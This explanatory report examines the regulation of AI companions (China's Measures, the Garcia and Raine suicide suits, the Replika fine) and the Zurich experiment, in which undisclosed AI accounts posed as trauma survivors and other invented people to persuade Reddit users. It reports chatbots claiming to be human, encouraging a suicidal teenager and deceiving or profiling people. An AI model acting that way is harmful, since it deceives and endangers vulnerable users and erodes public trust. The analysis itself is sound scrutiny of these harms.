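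Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, argues that American law leaves people to decide what relationship they want with a machine and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and their relationships as a matter for society. This fairly describes the first California and New York laws, but it fits the newer ones less well, since they restrict flattery and emotional appeals to children.

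### What companies changed

The companies behind China's biggest chatbots removed custom AI characters instead of adapting them. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a ByteDance companion app.

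The Measures didn't order these closures. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explains in Nandu's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that closing the whole feature was safer because users had created too many characters for the platforms to check one by one, and any of them might gradually turn from a useful tool into a companion.

Smaller apps changed less consistently. MoMood suspended its service in May, and by July it was checking adults' identities and limiting minors to English practice and help with their emotions. Xingye locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But when Beijing Daily's reporters tested Xingye's characters just after the Measures took effect, the notice that they were AI was in small grey text that was hard to see against the background. After about ten exchanges, one reporter got a pop-up offering a secret document that cost about 4 yuan to open. Chen Liang, a law school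 dean quoted by Xinhua, expects the Measures to move companies away from maximising engagement, but Xingye had not yet made that change when the reporters tested it.

Regulators had begun to act before July. In May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had the app EchoMe withdrawn for corrections after Nandu's reporters found sexual content and a mode for minors that users could skip. An industry researcher told Nandu that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters that broke its rules. In July, the national regulator began a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) reports that the campaign targets AI characters that produce suggestive content. Press reports up to mid-August 2026 described removals and corrections, but no fines under the Measures.

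### The costs of acting early

A rule that applies before anyone gets hurt has to define the danger in advance, and the Measures define it loosely. Zhang Linghan told Nandu that no numerical standard exists for when a chatbot is inducing addiction, or for when a user's distress requires a human to step in. If Juniper operated in China, it could not know whether a man who talks to Nora for four hours a day is dependent or just enjoys her company. Officials can decide such cases afterwards, but the Measures create no new right for users to sue, so court rulings may do little to settle what the rules mean. Technical standards could help, but a standards official quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) said in July that supporting standards were still to come.

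Dong and Wang object instead that the Measures give special protection only by age, and so overlook adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They propose screening users before they can use features such as a customised romantic partner, either by questionnaire or with medical evidence that users choose to provide. This would find some of the people most at risk, but it would also give companion companies psychological profiles of their customers.

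Vague rules also hurt users when companies respond by shutting everything down. Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend she had exchanged about 700,000 words with over two years, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman who cloned her boyfriend's voice after he died in a car accident in June. Four days after she finished, she learned that the platform would delete the clone, and she felt she had lost him again.

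This grief shows how dependent people had become, which a supporter of the Measures could cite in their defense. But an abrupt ending is a poor way to treat dependent people. Article 20 requires companies to give notice before closing a service, and Doubao gave about twelve days. The Measures don't require companies to help attached users through the loss or find them support elsewhere.

In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also support the people who turn to AI for comfort. One user in the column had told other people about her misfortunes, and they called her melodramatic, so a pop-up telling her to talk to her friends won't help her much. Many users have moved to other companion apps, and Beijing Daily found them exchanging advice on how to transfer a character's personality and get around the new restrictions.

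## Lawsuits and fines after harm: Character.AI and Replika

China's Measures try to prevent harm from companion apps. In the United States and Italy, the first big cases against these apps came when people were already using them, and relied on older laws about dangerous products, deceptive business practices and personal data. The best-known case arose from the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida.

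### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app Character.AI. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked before and after running Character Technologies. Judge Anne Conway summarised Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage of the case, a judge must treat them as true, and no court ever tested them.

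According to Garcia, the founders had built a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it because of the company's safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Its characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them, Daenerys, and felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked Daenerys what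 she would say if he could "come home" to her right now. The character urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia claimed that the app's design was defective because it didn't check ages, imitated people, and gave users no way to report problems or screen out indecent content. She also claimed that the defendants failed to warn of the dangers, were negligent in releasing the app, and deceived users with characters that posed as real people and licensed therapists. She sought to hold Google liable both as the supplier of a component and for knowingly helping Character.AI.

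### What the judge decided

In May 2025 Conway let most of these claims go ahead, including those against Google. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but it first had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. The company compared its characters to video games and social media, which the amendment protects, but didn't explain why words from a language model express anything. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that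 Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left her free to reconsider.

The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point because readers can get ideas from a text whether or not anyone meant to express them. But the case wouldn't have ended even if the court had protected the output as speech, since Garcia also complained about things other than words, such as the missing age checks.

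The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, and that strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. Courts seldom treat ideas or words as products, and have dismissed suits that blamed a video game for inspiring a killing. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

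That line is hard to draw for a chatbot. If a company trains a character to be clingy, that is a design choice, but it appears only in what the character says. Conway counted human mannerisms among the design choices, which suggests that a claimant can sue over a general pattern of speech but perhaps not over a single sentence.

Negligence raised a different problem, because Florida law doesn't normally make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. The main exception is for those who take custody of someone, as a hospital does. Conway instead relied on a general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take reasonable care.

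### The settlement and the changes at Character.AI

In January 2026 Garcia agreed in principle to settle with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to the Californian news station KEYT. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which follows the court dockets, reports that Garcia dismissed her case "with prejudice" on 15 October, so she can't bring it again. The settlement terms are not on the docket.

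A settlement gives a family money and spares them a trial, but it doesn't establish what happened. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared the blame. Conway never returned to the question of speech, and no appeals court reviewed her answer. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

Character.AI changed its service while the suits were pending. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) gives the deadline as 25 November and reports questions about how the company would verify ages. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers". In 2026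 Character.AI added more help for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

The ban on minors came a year after Garcia sued, a month after a federal agency demanded information from the company, and in the same month that Newsom signed SB 243 and senators introduced the GUARD Act. The lawsuits may have been the main reason, but we can't separate their effect from that of the other pressures by looking at the dates. A later improvement also doesn't prove that the earlier design was defective. American courts generally don't let claimants use later improvements as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise delay making their products safer.

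It is also unclear how much the changes achieved. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes a suit by Kentucky's attorney general over 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve and hurt themselves. Oberoi couldn't reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, which is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's test can easily miss a rare failure.

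### Proving that a conversation caused a death

If Garcia's case had gone to trial, she would have had to prove that the app was defective or that the company had failed to take the care it owed Sewell, and that this caused his death. As in other civil cases, she would have had to show that her claims were more likely than not to be true. The app would not have had to be the only cause. In many states, it is enough that the defect was a substantial factor.

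Causation is still difficult to prove, because the claimant must connect the death to the defect and not just to the app. For example, the app lacked an age check, but it was rated 12 and over and Sewell was 14, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia's lawyers would have needed to argue that a safe app would have used his age to treat him differently, for example by refusing romance. They would then have had to persuade a jury that he would probably have lived if the Daenerys chatbot had been less loving, which cannot be tested.

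The chat log is unusually good evidence, since most suicides leave no record of what a confidant said, but it can be read in more than one way. To a parent, a character that tells a suicidal boy to come home is encouraging him to die. The company could reply that the language model was continuing a love story and meant the phrase literally. A jury might think this defence makes things worse, because a product that can't distinguish the two meanings shouldn't engage in romantic role-play with children. But that argument is about whether the design was defective, and the jury would still have to decide whether a different reply would have stopped him.

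Other possible causes of Sewell's death include his diagnosed mood disorder, his trouble at school and the confiscation of his phone. A defendant would argue that these explain his death, while a claimant would argue that the app caused or worsened most of them. The therapist's opinion that social media was to blame doesn't help the company much, because the therapist had never heard of the app.

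Statistics could in principle help show whether a companion app caused a death. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers with a certain history die by suicide each year, and that the number is 15 among otherwise similar teenagers who use companion apps. The apps would then account for 5 of the 15 deaths, or one third, so a court that knew nothing else about a user who died would have to conclude that the app probably wasn't the cause. In general, if an app multiplies the risk by *r*, it accounts for (*r* − 1)/*r* of the deaths among users, which exceeds one half only when *r* is greater than 2. An app could therefore cause many deaths without any one family being able to prove its case from statistics alone. The family would need the chat log or other evidence that their child was more affected than most.

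It would be hard to measure how many deaths AI companions cause. Lonely and depressed teenagers may be the most likely to seek out a companion, so a higher death rate among users wouldn't show that companions caused it. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning vulnerable teenagers to a clingy chatbot.

Causation in a failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a warning would have changed what people did. The claim fails if the claimant already knew of the danger or wouldn't have read the warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the risks. The experiments on disclosure suggest that a warning might have had little effect on Sewell himself, but his mother wasn't attached to the Daenerys chatbot and could have deleted the app.

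### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

The lawsuits spread from companion apps to general assistants. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after Adam died at 16. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which resemble Garcia's: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, along with a breach of California's unfair competition law. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family.

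In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take that last figure as evidence that the safeguards worked as well as anyone could expect, or that OpenAI's software had repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger and continued the conversation.

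Other families and users filed similar suits, and in February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve of them, including the Raines', to be managed together. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all twelve until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. Lawyers who wanted it argued that having one judge would avoid inconsistent rulings and repeated work, since the cases concern the same product and expected defences. These lawyers blame ChatGPT's lasting memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability for making users dependent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight cases involve deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The last three were adults, whom most of the American companion laws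 protect much less than children.

Later suits test how far responsibility extends. One concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which the victims had never agreed to use ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Google's Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in a plan to kill herself. She used Gemini on a school laptop, and parents may have little say over what a school installs.

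State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of telling the public that its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Suing over misleading safety claims makes causation much easier, because the state usually has to prove that the claims were misleading, not that a conversation killed anyone. The states still describe suicides and delusions, but as evidence of what OpenAI should have known.

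By late October 2026, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

### Replika and Italian data law

Italy acted against a companion app more than a year before Garcia sued, and it didn't need to prove that anyone had been harmed. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order amounted to a ban, because Replika can't reply to users without processing what they type. Replika asked for a name, an email address and a gender but didn't check ages, and it didn't lock out users who revealed that they were children. The Garante also worried about sexual replies and the app's effect on emotionally fragile people. It lifted the order later that year on condition that Luka made changes.

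In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One ground was that Luka hadn't identified a lawful basis for each of its uses of personal data. The GDPR allows only a short list of these, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. Contracts were an especially doubtful basis for using children's data, since a child in Italy generally can't make a binding one. The Garante also found Luka's privacy notice inadequate.

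The other main ground was inadequate age checks. Luka said that Replika was only for adults, but in February 2023 the app had no means of keeping children out. Luka later added checks, but the Garante still found them deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the app.

Regulators used data law first largely because it already existed. The GDPR had applied since 2018, while the AI Act was still a draft in early 2023. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and it almost inevitably applies to companion apps because users tell them about their health, sex lives and families. It also lets regulators issue urgent orders based on risk.

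But the Garante had to fit its worries about a chatbot's behaviour into data protection rules. If Luka had had a lawful basis for processing personal data, written a clear notice and kept children out, the same grounds would have given the Garante little reason to object to a persona that begged a lonely adult to stay. A fine also goes to the state, so users who want compensation under the GDPR have to sue and show that the breach damaged them.

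### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In January 2025, campaign groups including the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika for misleading advertising and for a design that encouraged emotional dependence. That June, others complained to the FTC about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, and its investigations are normally confidential, so people who complain may hear nothing for years.

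In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they do with conversations. Luka was not on the list. The companies' answers could reveal evidence that private settlements keep hidden, but the inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's similar study of social media began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024, and at that pace the companion study would produce its report in 2029.

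### Software as a product in European law

Conway had to work out whether an app is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, includes software and AI systems in its definition of one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The Lisbon company launched Juniper in spring 2026, so the directive won't apply to the app until the company releases a new version or an update substantial enough to count as one.

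The directive makes companies liable for defects without requiring proof that they were careless. It covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so a user could have a claim if Nora made them clinically depressed, but not if Nora only made them miserable.

It also eases the burden of proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. This would help with questions about how a model works internally. It is less clear that it would help with the hardest question in Garcia's case, which is why a boy killed himself,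 because the difficulty there comes from the complexity of people rather than software.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, so Juniper could argue that Nora's words are only information. European courts may therefore have to distinguish an app from its expressions, as Conway did in Florida.

### Whether liability makes companies more careful

Lawsuits have revealed more about how these products affect particular people than any disclosure law has. Judges can make companies hand over internal documents, and families can win compensation that a regulator's fine wouldn't give them. The risk of having to pay damages should also make companies more careful, including about dangers that no legislator has thought of.

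That incentive works only if companies expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. Suppose a feature earns $10 million a year and leads to one death, for which a court would award $50 million. A company that bore the full cost would remove the feature. But if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the family discovers the link, sues and proves causation, the expected cost is $5 million, and keeping the feature is profitable. Punitive damages can raise the expected cost, as can a law such as SB 243 that sets a minimum sum per violation. Private settlements may lower it, because they make it harder for the next family to learn what went wrong.

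Liability is also slow. Garcia's case ended almost two years after she filed it, and more than two and a half years after her son's death.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia's dismissal, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had also struggled for revenue, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Two years earlier, Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehire its founders.

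Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, and a bankrupt company's assets can often be bought free of most old claims. A family that discovers next year that a character harmed their child in 2024 may have to share what is left with the other creditors, or try to prove that Google was also responsible.

The assets the company put up for sale included its users' conversations. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats of 2.1 million minors were at stake. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will go to the buyer with the app if the bankruptcy court approves the sale at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

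## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, and platform rules on bots

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on Reddit to find out how persuasive such accounts could be. Reddit users argued with the accounts without knowing they were AI, whereas people who used Character.AI or Replika had chosen to talk to a chatbot.

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules. The researchers chose r/changemyview, which had 3.8 million users according to the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta", so the forum already had a measure of persuasion.

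### How the experiment worked

The researchers never published their results, but an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. An AI model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the language model saw only the post. For a personalised one, a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

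In each case the system wrote 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes.

Many replies included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being raped at 15, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

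Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. The Decoder gives the total as 1,783. A language model labelled the comments, and they checked samples of the labels. In 43 per cent of comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. In 65 per cent, it appealed to personal experience, which it couldn't have had.

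### How persuasive the accounts were

According to the draft, personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 25) and generic replies 17 per cent (12 to 23). Replies from the model trained on past winning comments earned one 9 per cent of the time (5 to 14). Human comments earned one 3 per cent of the time, so the draft describes the AI accounts as three to six times as persuasive as people.

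That comparison is weak, because the researchers didn't randomly assign any posts to human writers. Their baseline was the success rate of everyone else who replied directly to posts on the forum, including people who wrote only one line. Each AI reply was the best of 16, and the posts were chosen to suit what the models knew. The draft also compares the accounts with individual users, which is somewhat fairer, and puts the personalised replies in the 98th percentile of experienced debaters.

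The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because they were later deleted. If people tend to delete posts when no reply has impressed them, this inflated the results, but it can't explain the whole gap. The three groups earned roughly 70 deltas from the 478 remaining posts, an average rate of about 15 per cent. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would still have been nearly 7 per cent.

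Some of the other users may also have been bots. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, point out that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so the researchers may have measured how well language models persuade other language models. Bots could also have written some of the baseline comments that were counted as human. A delta is also limited evidence of persuasion, because awarding one takes little effort and nobody checked whether the poster still held the new view a week later.

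The comparison between the AI groups is sounder, because assignment to them was random. It suggests that guessing people's ethnicity and politics, the most intrusive step in the experiment, achieved very little. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

The effect of the lies is harder to assess because nobody randomised which comments contained them. The deltas could have gone to good arguments, moving stories or both. The experiment mostly measured how persuasive a language model can be when it is free to invent first-hand accounts.

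A newer experiment suggests that covert AI persuasion may work less well outside debate forums. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

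People who post on r/changemyview have asked for counter-arguments, so their situation is closer to the open conversation. A bot that drops hints in a cookery forum might persuade far fewer people. But Kalla tested a chatbot that hid its purpose, whereas the Zurich accounts pretended to be people. Many such accounts could also give a false impression of what most people think.

### The reaction

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a note in which the team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

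The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

Reddit reacted more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was considering legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish. They issued a fuller apology and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

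### Was the experiment justified?

The best argument for the researchers is that propagandists won't ask for permission either. Most earlier studies used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, so their results may not hold on a real forum. Platforms and legislators need to know how large the danger is, and a warning that an AI might take part could change how people respond.

Research ethics sometimes allows deception. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that a committee may waive consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must afterwards tell the participants about the deception, explain the reason for it, and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community also needs permission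 from whoever looks after it, here the moderators.

The Zurich team didn't ask the moderators, and Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study out of the low-risk category. The design flaws also weaken the ethical case for the study. If the importance of the answer excuses the deception, the study has to be able to give a good answer, and this one had no proper control group.

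The researchers could have studied at least parts of the question in other ways. Alpert and Adams note that OpenAI had used material from the same forum to test persuasion by asking recruited testers to rate arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), which was partly funded by the University of Zurich, reports on a bot that openly identified itself as an AI. Neither approach measures how well an undisclosed bot persuades strangers. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking the forum's members in advance whether they would accept this general kind of deception. That would have kept individual bots secret, though the members might well have said no.

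The accounts also harmed the forum. Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would keep trusting that they weren't talking to bots. Anyone who shared an experience of rape with an AI account posing as a fellow survivor has particular reason to feel betrayed.

### Which rules the researchers broke, and who could have noticed

The researchers most clearly broke the subreddit's own rule against AI-generated comments, and they admitted doing so. But moderators had little more than their own judgement to enforce the rule with, and according to the draft, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the accounts' comments.

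Lee said that Reddit's user agreement and sitewide rules also prohibited the experiment. A moderator pointed to the rule against misleading impersonation of an individual or entity. That rule applies less clearly, because the accounts didn't pose as anyone in particular, and a company could argue that inventing a person isn't impersonation.

Reddit caught some of the accounts. The researchers disclosed 34, and Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 and left 13, although it is unclear whether the removals came before the disclosure. If Reddit's systems found the 21 unaided, they worked fairly well for software, but they did not protect the members who argued with the other 13.

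The university's ethics committee had the best chance to prevent the experiment, since it knew of the plan beforehand. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The recommendations were not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following them. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also say that the team switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university has since promised to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before they begin.

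The companies whose models wrote the replies would have had difficulty noticing the problem. The model's instructions for guessing people's traits, which 404 Media reprints, included a false statement that the users had given informed consent.

California's 2019 bot law didn't cover the accounts, because the researchers weren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. The EU's disclosure duty didn't yet apply, and even now a European team repeating the experiment might be exempt under the AI Act's research exemption. Data protection law might have been a bigger problem for the researchers. The EU's GDPR treats ethnicity and political opinions as sensitive data, even when someone has only inferred them, and it can apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor people inside it.

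### What Reddit changed

Reddit announced its main response to the wider problem of bots on 25 March 2026, in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Developers can register permitted bots, such as tools that help moderators, and Reddit then marks them with an "App" label (PPC Land, 2026). The label has appeared on account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Previously, Reddit labelled only what some of these apps posted.

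Reddit may also ask an account that behaves like a bot to show that a person is behind it, and restrict the account if it fails. Huffman expects this to be rare. The lightest check is a passkey, which requires a physical action, such as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. A stricter option is a biometric service such as World ID, which is meant to confirm that a user is a unique person without identifying them. Reddit would ask for government ID only where the law requires it.

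The Zurich accounts would probably have passed a passkey check. A researcher read every comment before an account posted it, so there was a person behind each account who could have pressed a fingerprint sensor when asked. A passkey doesn't show whether the same person has already verified other accounts, so one researcher could have unlocked all 34. A check that each account belongs to a different person would have been harder to get round, which is the appeal of the proof-of-human credentials that some researchers propose.

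Huffman also declined to restrict AI-written text across the site. He wants a human behind each account but lets each community decide whether that person may use AI to write. This is sensible for users who need help with English. But volunteer moderators must still enforce the rule the Zurich team most clearly broke, and the new labels and checks don't help them tell whether a person or an AI wrote a comment.

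The changes could also hurt real users. Reddit plans to count other people's accusations as a sign that an account is a bot, and PPC Land reports fears that users will accuse people whose opinions they dislike. Moderators also complained that bot farms were using a feature that lets people hide their posting history, but hiding that history would have protected posters from the Zurich team's profiling.

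Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, which PPC Land describes as a long-standing rate and not a result of the new policy. In July 2026 Reddit also reported that its AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026), and cancel nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). These figures count only what Reddit caught, so nobody can use them to work out what share of bots it misses. The bots it misses are likely to be those that write most like people.

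### Rules on other platforms

X lets the operators of harmless bots label them as automated, and TechSpot compares Reddit's new label to X's. As of 2025, X also required developers to get approval before running a bot that uses AI to write replies. These rules work mainly on developers who use X's official tools, because a bot that works through an ordinary browser looks like any other user.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that pretend to be independent but are run by the same person or group. Facebook also expects people to use the name they go by in everyday life. An account for an invented abuse survivor therefore breaks Facebook's rules whether a person or a machine writes the posts. Reddit can't easily copy the name rule, because its users are pseudonymous and many discuss things they wouldn't under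 their own names.

Meta has also created its own AI personas. In January 2025 it deleted several after a public backlash, including "Liv", whose profile described a Black queer mother of two. Meta had labelled these accounts as AI, but many people still objected to a company making up a Black woman's life, which suggests that a label doesn't settle every complaint about invented identities.

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic video and bans using automated systems to inflate views, likes or comments. As of 2025, it had no general rule requiring AI accounts to disclose that they were AI when commenting on other people's videos.

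### Tests of enforcement

A platform can't enforce its rules on bots if it can't find the bots, and researchers have tested platforms' detection by breaking the rules on purpose. In 2019 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence spent €300 on fake likes, comments, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later about four fifths of them were still online. In 2024 Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame published a harmless test post from a bot on all eight platforms they tried, including Reddit, X, Facebook and Instagram.

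Both tests are now out of date because platforms and bots have changed a great deal. The second also shows only that a bot could get onto a platform, since one harmless post gives the platform little to detect. The Zurich experiment unintentionally provided a harder and more recent test. Its accounts posted for months, tried to influence people, and earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

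*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking AI that had more trouble, even though its YouTube account openly said it was an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, and its makers guessed that the spam filter had reacted either to links or to the disclosure. More comments stayed up after they dropped the links and posted less often. The profile still said it was an AI, so the removals were probably caused by the links or by how often it posted. This was one account, and the paper gives no removal rate. But if filters did penalise disclosure, even by accident, they would encourage bot makers to hide that their accounts are AI, as in the Zurich case.

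### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates the platforms that host AI accounts. It requires every online platform to apply its own rules diligently and to give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account. All but the smallest platforms must also let users challenge these decisions, so a person mistaken for a bot can appeal.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as "very large". The Commission has designated Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, but it had not designated Reddit when the Zurich experiment took place. Each year a very large platform must assess the risks it creates for elections, public debate and users' rights, including how fake or automated accounts add to those risks. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay an independent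 auditor to check its compliance. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

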